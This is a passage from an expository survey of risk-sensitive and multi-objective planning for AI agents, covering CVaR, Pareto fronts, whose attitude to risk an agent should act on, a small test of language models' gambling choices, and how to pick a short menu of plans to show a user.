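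The agent could also change α during the plan. Before the toss, the pessimist doubles the probability of losing, from 50% to 100%. If the agent also doubles α after a loss, from 0.5 to 1, it will judge the rest of the plan by its plain average and gamble as intended. Moghimi and Ku use this calculation to explain a plan they have already found. They work out which risk attitude would make the plan look best at each later stage.

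In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that finds a plan using changing risk levels, and many later papers built on it. Hau and colleagues published counterexamples to the method in 2023. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to the way the planner works backwards. It picks a pessimistic reweighting of probabilities separately for each state and risk level. When these reweightings don't fit together into one reweighting of whole runs, the planner overestimates the plan's CVaR. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the current state and risk level is best for every starting α. They recommend training separate policies for particular risk levels, so an agent that offers plans from cautious to bold may need one training run for each.

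### Showing risk as a trade-off

The agent can plan without first choosing a or α by treating the average and the worst case as two objectives. The sure saving is then (50, 50) and the gamble is (60, 0). Neither dominates the other, so both belong on the Pareto front. The manager can see that the gamble offers 10 more on average, but its worst case is 50 lower. If she puts weight w on the average and 1 − w on the worst case, the sure saving scores 50 and the gamble scores 60w, so the gamble is better only when w is above 5/6.

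Planners can still discard some options. A third firm offering an even chance of 90 or 30 has scores of (60, 30), which dominate those of the original gamble. This assumes that the manager never enjoys risk, since a manager who enjoys risk might prefer a chance of 120 to a chance of 90.

Planners that work backwards with sets of vectors can also use the average and the worst case as objectives. At each chance event, the planner averages the averages and takes the lowest of the worst cases. If one partial plan dominates another, replacing the dominated one can't reduce either score of the whole plan, so the planner can safely prune it. But the planner can't fill the gaps in the front with lotteries, as it could when every objective was an average. A coin toss between the sure saving and the gamble averages 55 and has a worst case of 0. The gamble dominates it because it has the same worst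 case and a higher average.

A worst case can make a plan look more dangerous than it is. An option with a 99.9% chance of saving 100 and a 0.1% chance of saving none has a worst case of 0, the same as the even gamble, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 99. CVaR is therefore often more informative to display, although it is harder to plan with.

Variance is a riskier choice of objective because it penalises outcomes above the average as well as those below it. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans spacecraft missions by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, a long-established method from portfolio theory. The even gamble has a variance of 3,600, so with a multiplier of 0.02 it scores 60 − 72 = −12. The agent would therefore prefer a plan that certainly saves nothing, which scores 0, even though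 the gamble can never do worse.

### Several objectives under chance

When a plan has several uncertain scores, the agent also has to decide whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging the scores. Suppose utility is the product of two scores, as it might be for someone who wants a balance between them. One plan gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chances, and the other gives (4, 4) for certain.

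| Plan | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 × 5 = 25 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| Sure (4, 4) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |

Researchers call the utility of the average "scalarised expected returns" (SER), written u(E[R]), and the average utility "expected scalarised returns" (ESR), written E[u(R)]. Here u is the utility function and R is the vector of total scores from one run. The two are equal when utility is a weighted sum of the scores, so anyone who plans with fixed weights can ignore the difference.

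The choice depends on whether the principal cares about average results or each individual result. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a commuter who wants to keep within a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75% of the time. One late train matters little to her if the month goes well, so the agent should apply her utility to the averages. Another commuter can't be late on any day. The agent has to apply his utility to each journey before averaging, because an early arrival on Monday doesn't make up for a late one on Tuesday. A patient choosing a treatment is like the second commuter, because the treatment will probably happen only once.

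In the product example, the best choice can depend on how many times the manager runs the plan. If she runs the lottery n times independently and judges only the average scores at the end, her expected utility is 25(1 − 1/n). This is 0 for one run, 12.5 for two and about 16.7 for three. The sure (4, 4) gives 16, so she should choose it for one or two runs and the lottery for three or more.

Some decisions have consequences on more than one timescale. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving a toxic substance. Each worker's dose depends on the task and the worker's skill, and the utility functions penalise doses above about 25 a day or 400 a month. When the agent applied utility to each day separately, it kept the most skilled worker on the most toxic task. That worker received about 17.5 a day,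 which is safe for a single day but adds up to about 525 over thirty days.

When the agent applied utility to each month's total, it rotated the workers and kept everyone's total near 400, but workers sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When it applied utility to long-run averages, it protected the two more experienced workers and left the third with the worst task. An agent that combined all three timescales favoured the experienced workers even more. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and that it might not notice this need from the monthly totals alone. They present the experiment as an illustration. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three runs of each, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences in behaviour.

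### Coverage sets for average utility

If the principal cares about average utility, the agent can't discard a plan just because another has a better average on every objective. The lottery's average of (5, 5) dominates the sure plan's (4, 4), so an ordinary Pareto front would leave out the sure plan, even though it is better for a principal whose utility is the product of the two scores. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which one treatment either works fully with no comfort or gives full comfort without working, and the other reliably scores 0.45 on both effectiveness and comfort.

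The agent needs to compare whole distributions instead. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, base their comparison on first-order stochastic dominance, a standard idea in economics. With two objectives, plan X dominates plan Y if, for every pair of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to score at or below both. The sure plan doesn't dominate the lottery, because it always scores at or below (4, 4) and the lottery never does. The lottery doesn't dominate the sure plan either, because it has an even chance of scoring at or below (0, 10) and the sure plan has none. The agent therefore keeps both.

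Röpke and colleagues strengthen the test by also requiring X to be strictly better on at least one objective alone. The plans not dominated under this test form the distributional undominated set. The paper proves that this set contains the whole Pareto front and, when there are two objectives, the best plans for every principal who is "multivariate risk-averse". Such a principal prefers an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) to an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0), because she wants to avoid the outcome that is bad on both objectives.

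A principal with a product utility has the opposite preference, since those two lotteries are worth 0 and 50 to her. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to her, even though Röpke and colleagues use a product utility in their own medical example. The set keeps the patient's best treatment in that example, but it can omit the best plan in other problems. Suppose plan X gives (11, 0) or (0, 11) and plan Y gives (10, 10) or (0, 0), with each plan's two outcomes equally likely. X dominates Y by their definition, so the planner discards Y, even though Y is worth 50 to the principal and X is worth 0.

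The sets are also large. Röpke and colleagues generated random problems of three sizes, five of each, and computed the sets with a learning algorithm:

| States | Steps | Plans in the set | Share on the Pareto front | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 40% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 5 | 372 | 6% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 15 | 7 | 639 | 3% | 17 hours |

The sets would have grown even faster if the distributions had not been rounded and similar ones merged. A stricter test, which also removes any plan dominated by a mixture of other plans, still left about half of the plans in the largest problems. Real problems may have more structure than random ones, but an agent that maximizes the average utility of outcomes should expect far more candidate plans than one that maximizes the utility of the average outcome.

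### Algorithms that learn whole distributions

Hayes and colleagues point out in their practical guide that the ordinary Bellman equation also fails when an agent plans for average utility and the utility is non-linear. As with Chebyshev scores, the values of separate steps then don't add up to the value of the whole run. Suppose the agent's last choice is between (4, 4) and (1, 9), and utility is again the product. If it has earned nothing so far, (4, 4) is better, by 16 to 9. If it has already earned (2, 0), the totals are (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the second option is better, by 27 to 24. So the best action depends on what the agent has already earned as well as on its current state.

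*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding the running totals to the state and rewarding each action by how much it changes the utility of those totals. The agent that has earned (2, 0) has a utility of 0, so choosing (1, 9) brings a reward of 27. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, so an ordinary single-objective algorithm can maximise it. The drawback is a much larger state space, because the running totals can take any value. The full method can also apply a further function to the averages of several utilities, so it covers both criteria and combinations of the two. It learns from a fixed set of past runs, which is useful when experimenting would be dangerous.

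Distributional methods estimate the probabilities of all possible totals, not only their average. Many store a list of quantiles, such as the total that a plan exceeds in 90% of cases, from which an agent can calculate several measures of risk. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm maximises any weighted average of the quantiles that gives at least as much weight to bad outcomes as to good ones. These averages include CVaR, mixtures of CVaR and the average, and Buchak's rule with u(x) = x and r(p) = p². *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) also represents a risk preference as weights on quantiles. For tasks of fixed length without discounting, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that a planner tracking running totals can maximise any expected utility, and its framework allows for several objectives.

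With several objectives, the agent also has to choose which distributions to learn. *Momba* (2026) reports nearly identical performance whether its network learns a separate distribution for each objective or one distribution for the combined score. Separate distributions are easier to reuse when the weights change, but they don't record which scores occur together. For example, one plan might give (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another (10, 10) or (0, 0). On each objective, both plans give 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. But if the principal's utility is the product of the two scores, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 50. An agent can tell the plans apart only by learning the joint distribution, which grows quickly as objectives are added. With four objectives and 50 possible values for each, a table of the joint distribution has more than six million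 entries.

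## Whose attitude to risk should an agent act on?

Each scoring rule in the last section has a setting for caution, such as *a* in exponential utility or α in CVaR, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot, and she ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made her. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether she has lost anything she values. She hasn't if she is cautious only as a way of getting money, but if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk, the adviser harmed her even though the bet paid off.

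### A proxy or a tool

A proxy agent represents its user, so it should take the risks she would take herself, and its developer has to match its attitude to risk to hers. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results. Its developer usually offers a few versions, each with a fixed attitude to risk, and the user picks one based on its track record. A proxy makes more sense for an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its decisions as hers.

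Clatterbuck and colleagues model their tool on the short list of funds that American employers offer for retirement savings. The broker Charles Schwab published one such list with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, would have returned 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one, with 80% in stocks, would have returned 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44%. A moderate portfolio would have fallen in between. Experts have already ruled out the extremes, so the list has no portfolio made up entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds.

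An investor can compare these figures without knowing α. The developer of a travel agent could publish similar figures, such as the share of flights missed and the average wait at the airport. But a proxy fitted to one person has a much shorter record, and other people's results aren't a good guide to how it will perform.

### Can an agent find out how cautious someone is?

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between lotteries. In an experiment by Holt and Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people chose ten times between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Between 56% and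 81% of the participants, depending on the condition, were more cautious than that.

People's answers to questions about risk are a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. Holt and Laury found that participants were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and that higher stakes increased their caution only when the money was real. Their 2014 review found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method used to measure caution. People also appear much more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them.

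Asking a general question seems to work better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that people's stated willingness to take risks was a fairly reliable guide to their overall attitude to risk. Their reports of past behaviour, including traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation, were fairly reliable too. These reports also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs.

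Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should rely on general self-reports and records of real decisions, such as a trading history, before hypothetical lotteries. They think this favours fixed classes over proxies. An answer on a scale from 0 to 10 is too coarse to set α precisely, while a model fitted closely to inconsistent lottery choices will partly learn quirks of the questions. They propose five classes, illustrated by when an agent would have the user arrive for an international flight:

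| Willingness to take risks | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

As the agent learns how much risk a user accepts in one kind of decision, it can adjust its behaviour for that kind of decision only. If a cautious user keeps booking short layovers, the agent should not start making bolder investments for her.

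The case against lottery questions is stronger than the case for these five classes. In the German survey, a single factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk across areas such as driving, health and money. The rest depended on the area, so a person may risk missing a flight by arriving late at the airport but keep her savings in cash. Holt and Laury's review also found little evidence that lottery choices explain the risks people say they take in daily life, which is hard to reconcile with the German experiments. Clatterbuck and colleagues say their scheme needs more research, partly because some users might be happier with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own.

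Buchak argues that an agent that knows nothing about a user should, by default, assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive anyway, but he doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can harm people too, since a bold investor with a cautious agent loses a chance of higher returns. Assuming that this harm matters less than losing money already means being cautious on the investor's behalf.

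### One bet or a hundred

Many people would refuse an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, although the average gain is 50. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so someone who follows the rule would refuse it too. If they can take 100 such bets with independent outcomes, their average total gain is 5,000. They lose money overall only if they win 33 bets or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Under the same rule, the whole series is worth about 4,155, so they should accept it.

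A user may face such a bet only once, but the designer of an agent with a hundred users decides how it handles all hundred bets. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the agent represents. It may represent the user, or whoever would otherwise have made the single decision, or it may represent someone who controls many such decisions at once, such as a designer or regulator.

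One of Thoma's examples has the same structure as the bet. A rescue centre can send a team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Compared with the certain rescue, the gamble saves two more people or one fewer. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But over 100 independent choices, always gambling saves 150 people on average and has only a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. She thinks someone deciding all 100 cases would be unreasonably cautious to refuse the gambles.

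In another example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane because that rules out killing two people. Across 100,000 such cases, always staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and always changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

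An agent that acts on behalf of its user should be able to share her caution, while one that acts on behalf of its designer should maximise its average score on its objectives. Thoma observes that designers typically already build agents to maximise this average. This is a choice about risk that designers rarely acknowledge.

She finds good reasons for and against leaving the decision to users. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and users may feel responsible for what their agents do. But a designer who builds in users' caution has to ignore the fact that the overall result will almost certainly be worse. Luck also partly determines which cars ever meet a stumbling pedestrian, so it seems unfair to blame only the owners of those that do.

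Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't settle how the agent should choose. If the agent follows the users' caution, its designers may have to answer for extra deaths they could have prevented. But a user may have to answer for a rescue that saved nobody, when one person could have been saved for certain, if the agent instead maximizes the average number of lives saved.

The designer's argument also holds only over enough decisions. Thoma considers a version of the rescue in which the gamble has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so it still saves slightly more on average than the safe choice, 1.02 against 1. But over 100 rescues, the gamble has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe choice, and that chance falls to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. By the same reasoning, a user whose agent makes thousands of small trades a year can adopt the designer's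 view for herself, because she faces the whole series.

### When losses come together or fall on different people

Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of trading agents. If a hundred agents run on the same model and read the same news, many of them will make the same mistake at once. Suppose each takes the bet on 200 or −100, but some of the bets win or lose together:

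| How the bets are linked | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5,000 | 0.04% | 4,155 |
| Ten batches of ten | 5,000 | 17% | 2,357 |
| All win or lose together | 5,000 | 50% | −2,500 |

An agent that maximises the average accepts the bets in all three cases. But when the bets all win or lose together, the designer faces a single bet that wins 20,000 or loses 10,000, and has as much reason for caution as a user with one bet. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of the harm that fast, correlated systems can do. They also worry that large numbers of bold agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to keep up.

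Cars can also share the same error. If every car in a fleet estimates the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes at 0.1% and the true figure is 0.2%, changing lanes kills 400 people on average instead of 200. That is more than the 300 killed by staying in lane, and repeating the choice won't correct the error.

An overall gain can also leave many people worse off. A firm that owns all hundred bets can cover its losses from its winnings. But if a hundred people have one bet each, about fifty of them lose 100, and the overall gain doesn't help them unless the winners share it. If the loss is a death, the winners can't make up for it by sharing.

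Thoma sets aside whether risks are spread fairly, but the answer can strengthen or weaken the designer's case. If everyone is equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car, changing lanes cuts everyone's risk of death by a third. Even a very cautious person then has a reason to want it, since her own chance of dying doesn't depend on how many others die with her. But if some people mostly walk and others mostly drive, changing lanes protects the walkers by putting the drivers at risk. The drivers could reasonably ask why a lower total risk should settle the matter.

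### Agents that can be cut off

An agent can also take risks that neither its user nor its designer wants. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when their budget runs out. Every gain or loss changes the budget, which can't fall below zero. An agent with a budget of 10 therefore never counts a loss of more than 10, even if its principal loses far more.

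In one example, an assistant has one reply left to give, and the user's remaining patience is worth 10. A moderately detailed reply earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed reply earns 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100. The moderately detailed reply is better on average, earning 7 rather than 4.5. But if losses are capped at 10, the averages become 8 and 9, so an agent told only to maximise total reward gives the very detailed reply.

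Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget behaves as if there were no cut-off. An agent with a small budget can become too cautious when it has a long task ahead, because it would lose all its later rewards if it ran out, but it gambles near the end. A larger penalty doesn't help, since the agent treats a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 10. The designer can instead raise the reward for a safe action that never leads to the same outcomes as the risky one, such as asking the user for more detail. If no such action exists, changing the rewards may not solve the problem. These results assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities and has a single resource.

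The paper also tests five language models on a similar game. The player starts with $1. In each round, the player can take a sure $1 or accept an even chance of winning or losing $10, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds, gambling first and then playing as well as possible yields $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for taking the sure dollar first. With ten rounds, it is better to start with the sure dollar.

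| Models | Three rounds, time to think | Three rounds, quick answer | Ten rounds, time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gamble | Sure dollar | Sure dollar |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sure dollar | Not reported | Sure dollar |

The three models in the first row are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their apparent caution depended on how much thinking the prompt allowed, so a developer who measures a model's attitude to risk under one setting can't assume it holds under another. But Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as qualitative, without statistical weight, and newer models have replaced all five. The prompt also included an instruction to maximise expected return, which gambling did in the short game, so the gambling need not show a taste for risk.

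The test also cannot show how alignment training, which developers use to make a model helpful and safe, affects the model's attitude to risk, because all five models were finished products that differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give the same choices to one model before and after that training.

### Would a choice of risk profiles be enough?

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards letting users choose from a few ready-made profiles. This suits someone who bears the results herself and can compare the profiles' records, as an investor can with the three portfolios. She still needs to know whether a cautious profile applies to each bet separately or to the year's total, since that can decide whether the agent accepts a hundred independent bets or refuses them all. The profiles' yearly results would show her the difference.

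Offering the owner of a car a choice of profiles doesn't help the pedestrian, who has no say in it. If the owner picks a cautious profile, the car stays in its lane, and the pedestrian bears a 0.3% risk of death so that the owner can avoid any chance of killing two people. When strangers bear the losses, a regulator has a better claim than the owner to set the car's attitude to risk. Profiles also give little protection to a firm whose trading agents all follow the same signals, because the firm can be exposed to one very large bet even if every customer chose a moderate profile.

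## Which few plans should be shown?

An agent that has computed every plan that could be best still has to decide which ones to show the principal. The office manager could easily read all four undominated plans for her move, but the twenty-step job described earlier has more than a million plans on its Pareto front. Neighbouring plans on that front differ by a single point, so the manager would spend most of her time on differences she doesn't care about.

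Still, a principal who read instantly and never picked the wrong plan would lose nothing by seeing them all, because she could ignore the ones she didn't want. The only reasons to keep the menu short are the time it takes to read, the risk of a wrong choice, and the computation needed to produce the plans. To weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of a wider choice, the agent needs a measure of a menu's value.

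### What a menu is worth

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, use the expected utility of selection, which is the average utility of the plan the principal would pick from the menu:

EUS(S) = Σ P(x) × E[u(x) | x]

The sum runs over the plans x on the menu S. P(x) is the probability that she picks x, and E[u(x) | x] is the average utility of x when she picks it. If she always picks the plan that is best for her, the formula reduces to the average of the highest utility on the menu.

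Suppose the agent knows that the manager's utility is a weighted sum but treats every weight w on money from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average utility is 6 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 5.5 for D, so B is the best single plan. From a menu of A and D, the manager picks D if w is below 7/15 and A if w is above 7/15. D averages about 7.37 in the first case and A about 7.87 in the second, so the menu's average utility is 7/15 × 7.37 + 8/15 × 7.87 ≈ 7.63.

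A menu's regret for a given value of w is the score of the best available plan minus the score of the best plan on the menu. The largest regret across all values of w is the most the manager could lose because the agent left plans out.

| Menu | Expected utility of selection | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7.00 | 3.0 |
| A, D | 7.63 | 1.2 |
| B, D | 7.50 | 2.0 |
| A, B | 7.33 | 3.0 |
| A, C | 7.25 | 2.0 |
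| B, C | 7.13 | 2.0 |
| C, D | 6.40 | 5.0 |
| A, B, D | 7.83 | 0.0 |

The best pair is A and D, which leaves out B, the best single plan. B is a good choice for an agent that has to guess, because it is never more than 3 points short of the best plan. On a menu of two, each plan only has to suit the people who would pick it, and A and D each suit their own half of the range better than B does. A and D also have the smallest maximum regret of any pair, 1.2, which occurs at w = 7/15, where they score the same and B is best.

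An agent that builds its menu one plan at a time misses this pair. It starts with B, then adds D because D raises the value most, so its two-plan menu is worth 7.50. An agent that lists the plans with the highest averages does worse. B comes first, A and C tie for second, and the resulting pairs are worth 7.33 and 7.13.

The gap can be much larger. Viappiani and Boutilier take an example from Price and Messinger with four laptops. Two balance battery life against speed, and the other two each excel at one and are nearly useless on the other. If half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life, each balanced laptop has an average utility of 0.55 and each extreme one 0.525. But a menu of the two balanced laptops is worth 0.6, while a menu of the two extreme ones is worth 1.0, the highest possible value.

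All the office-move figures depend on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. The manager who insists on a minimum of staff time would still miss C if the agent showed her A, B and D.

### What reading and mistakes cost

Showing the best pair instead of B alone adds 0.63 to the value, but adding a third plan adds only another 0.20. Suppose we subtract 0.3 points for the time the manager spends reading each plan after the first. B alone is still worth 7.00, A and D together are worth 7.33, and A, B and D are worth 7.23, so the agent should show two plans. Two is the right number for any deduction between 0.20 and 0.63 per extra plan.

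The agent should also show fewer plans as it learns more about the manager's preferences. If it learns that money matters more to the manager than time, so that w is at least 1/2, A becomes the best single plan, with an average value of 8.00. Adding B raises the value to 8.17, but this gain of 0.17 is less than the 0.3 penalty for reading another plan, so the agent should show only A.

Mistakes in choosing from a menu can cancel its entire benefit. The simplest model assumes that the principal picks each wrong plan with the same probability, however bad it is for her. The table gives the value of the three best pairs of plans when the manager sometimes picks the worse plan.

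| Menu | Never | 10% of the time | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 7.63 | 7.26 | 7.07 | 6.88 | 6.69 |
| B, D | 7.50 | 7.25 | 7.13 | 7.00 | 6.88 |
| A, B | 7.33 | 7.17 | 7.08 | 7.00 | 6.92 |
| B alone | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

A and D are the best pair only while the manager makes few mistakes, because she loses a lot if she picks the wrong one of two extreme plans. Once she errs more than about 10.5% of the time, B and D are better. Once she errs more than 20% of the time, B alone beats every pair. A third plan wouldn't help at that point. If she picks each of the two wrong plans 20% of the time, the menu of A, B and D is worth 6.83.

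People are probably less likely to make a mistake when the stakes are high, and the logistic model takes this into account. If two plans differ in utility by z, the chance of picking the worse one is:

1 / (1 + exp(γz))

Here γ is a positive number that sets how reliably the person chooses. With γ = 1, she picks the worse plan 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and less than 1% of the time when the gap is 5. Over all values of w, she would pick the worse of A and D about 9% of the time. Most of these mistakes would happen when w is close to 7/15 and the two plans are almost equally good, so they would reduce the value she gets by 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.35 if she made them equally often at every w. The menu of A and D would still be worth 7.52.

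Viappiani and Boutilier prove a limit on this loss. As the gap between two plans grows, a wrong choice loses more but becomes less likely. The average loss, which is the gap times the error rate, is greatest at a gap of about 1.28/γ, where the person errs 22% of the time and loses 0.28/γ on average. With two plans, her average loss can't exceed that, whatever the agent believes about her preferences. With three plans, the limit is about 0.46/γ.

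So the agent needs to know what kind of mistakes its principal makes as well as how many. A manager who errs mainly when plans are almost equally good can safely choose between two extremes, but one who sometimes misreads the menu altogether is safer with B. A later section covers experiments on how often people choose badly from menus of different lengths.

### Why the best menu is also the best question

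The manager's choice also shows the agent which side of a boundary her weight lies on. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under certain assumptions, the best menu of a given size is also the most informative choice question of that size. Under those assumptions, an agent that can show her only two plans doesn't have to choose between the two she is most likely to want and the two whose comparison would reveal most about her.

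To compare the two uses, suppose the agent asks the manager which of two plans she prefers, then carries out whichever of the five plans has the highest average utility given her answer. The value of the question is the average utility of the plan she ends up with.

| Pair | Value as a menu | Value as a question | Plans the agent carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 7.633 | 7.633 | A or D |
| A, C | 7.250 | 7.625 | A or D |
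| C, D | 6.400 | 7.600 | A or D |
| B, D | 7.500 | 7.500 | B or D |
| B, C | 7.125 | 7.469 | B or D |
| A, B | 7.333 | 7.333 | A or B |

Every pair is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a menu, because the agent can always carry out the plan the manager picks. C and D are the worst menu in the table but almost the best question. If she prefers C to D, then w is above 0.4, and the agent's best choice is A, which wasn't in the question.

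The proof turns each question into a menu. In the question about A and C, anyone with w above 1/2 answers A and gets A, and anyone with w below 1/2 answers C and gets D. If the agent instead offers a menu of A and D, everyone can still pick the plan they would have received, so nobody does worse. But someone with w = 0.48, who would have received D, is better off with A and can now pick it. The menu is therefore worth slightly more than the question, 7.633 against 7.625.

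The same step works for every question, so no question is worth more than the best menu. The best menu is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a menu. It is therefore also the best question, and its two values are equal.

It follows that the agent doesn't need to ask about imaginary plans, such as one that costs nothing and takes half the staff's time. Viappiani and Boutilier show that some question about real plans is always at least as good. Their argument covers any question with two possible answers, including whether w is above some number, so no such question can be worth more to the agent than offering A and D.

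A similar result holds for an agent that has no probabilities and wants to limit the largest regret. The menu that minimizes the largest regret, when used as a question, also minimizes the regret that remains after the least helpful answer. Whichever of A and D the manager says she prefers, the agent can carry out that plan with a regret of at most 1.2.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the principal already has a utility function, that it belongs to the family the agent is considering, and that seeing the options doesn't change it. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences as they decide, but argue that an agent still needs ways to uncover the preferences that result. The theorem also covers only one question followed by a decision. An agent that can ask several questions may do better by starting with one that is less useful by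 itself but makes the next one more useful.

Some kinds of mistakes weaken the result more than others. If the principal picks each wrong plan with the same small probability, the theorem still holds with one change: the best menu of at most k plans is also the best question with at most k options. The "at most" is necessary because an extra plan can now make a menu worse.

With the logistic model, the best menu may not be the best question, but it is close. The difference in value can't exceed the limit on the loss from mistakes, which is 0.28/γ for a pair. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example in which the two differ, with five items whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a user choosing between items whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the worse one 48% of the time. The best menu is worth 0.555, while the best question is a different pair, worth 0.570. The best single item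 is worth 0.550, so adding a second item to the menu hardly helps.

### Finding the menu without trying every set

An agent can find the best pair of plans for the office move by checking every pair. With 187 plans, there are 17,391 pairs and more than a million sets of three. Viappiani and Boutilier searched a database of 187 rental flats for the best menus. The search took 2.6 seconds for menus of two flats and 98 seconds for menus of three, and they did not attempt an exact search for menus of five.

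Adding one plan at a time took less than a tenth of a second even for seven flats. This greedy method has a guarantee because menus have diminishing returns. Plan D adds 1.63 to a menu that contains only A, but 0.50 to a menu that already contains A and B. In general a plan never adds more to a menu than it would have added to part of that menu. When that is true, and the principal makes no mistakes, a classic result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that a greedy menu of k plans has at least this share of the best menu's value:

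1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

The formula gives 75% for two plans and approaches 63% as k grows. In the office move, the greedy pair, B and D, reaches 98%.

But the guarantee is a percentage of the maximum utility, measured from the scale's zero, so it is weaker than it sounds. Three quarters of 7.63 is 5.72, and the agent could get 7.00 by showing B alone. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the manager's choices, but any menu would then reach more than 75% of the maximum. If the principal picks wrong plans at a constant rate, the guarantee falls to about 37%, and it holds only on average over the random choices of a modified algorithm.

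Another method uses the step from the proof to improve a menu. The agent starts with any set of plans, works out which plan it would carry out after each possible choice, and makes those plans its new menu. It repeats this until the menu stops changing. Starting from C and D, it reaches A and D in one step. Starting from B and C, it reaches B and D and may stop there. Managers who prefer B to D have an average w of 2/3, at which A and B score the same, so the agent moves on to A and D only if it breaks the tie in favour of A.

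This method took about a hundredth of a second for the flats. In simulations with pairs of flats, the greedy method did almost as well as the exact search, and the improvement method did somewhat worse. With users who followed the logistic model, the value of the greedy menus rose as they grew to eight flats and then slowly fell. The users were simulated, with utility functions that matched the agent's assumptions, so eight is not an estimate of how many flats a person can usefully compare.

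### Building a menu when plans are expensive

A database of flats already contains the options, but an agent that plans deliveries or journeys may need a long search to find a single plan, and the number of possible plans can be infinite. In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012) therefore build the set of plans during the search. They show the user one set rather than revising it after each comment, because each revision would require more planning.

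If the planner knows which attributes matter and has a probability distribution over their weights, it rates a set of plans by its Integrated Convex Preference. Researchers in operations research developed this measure to compare sets of schedules. With two attributes to keep low, time t and cost c, it is:

ICP(S) = ∫ h(w) × min [w × t(p) + (1 − w) × c(p)] dw

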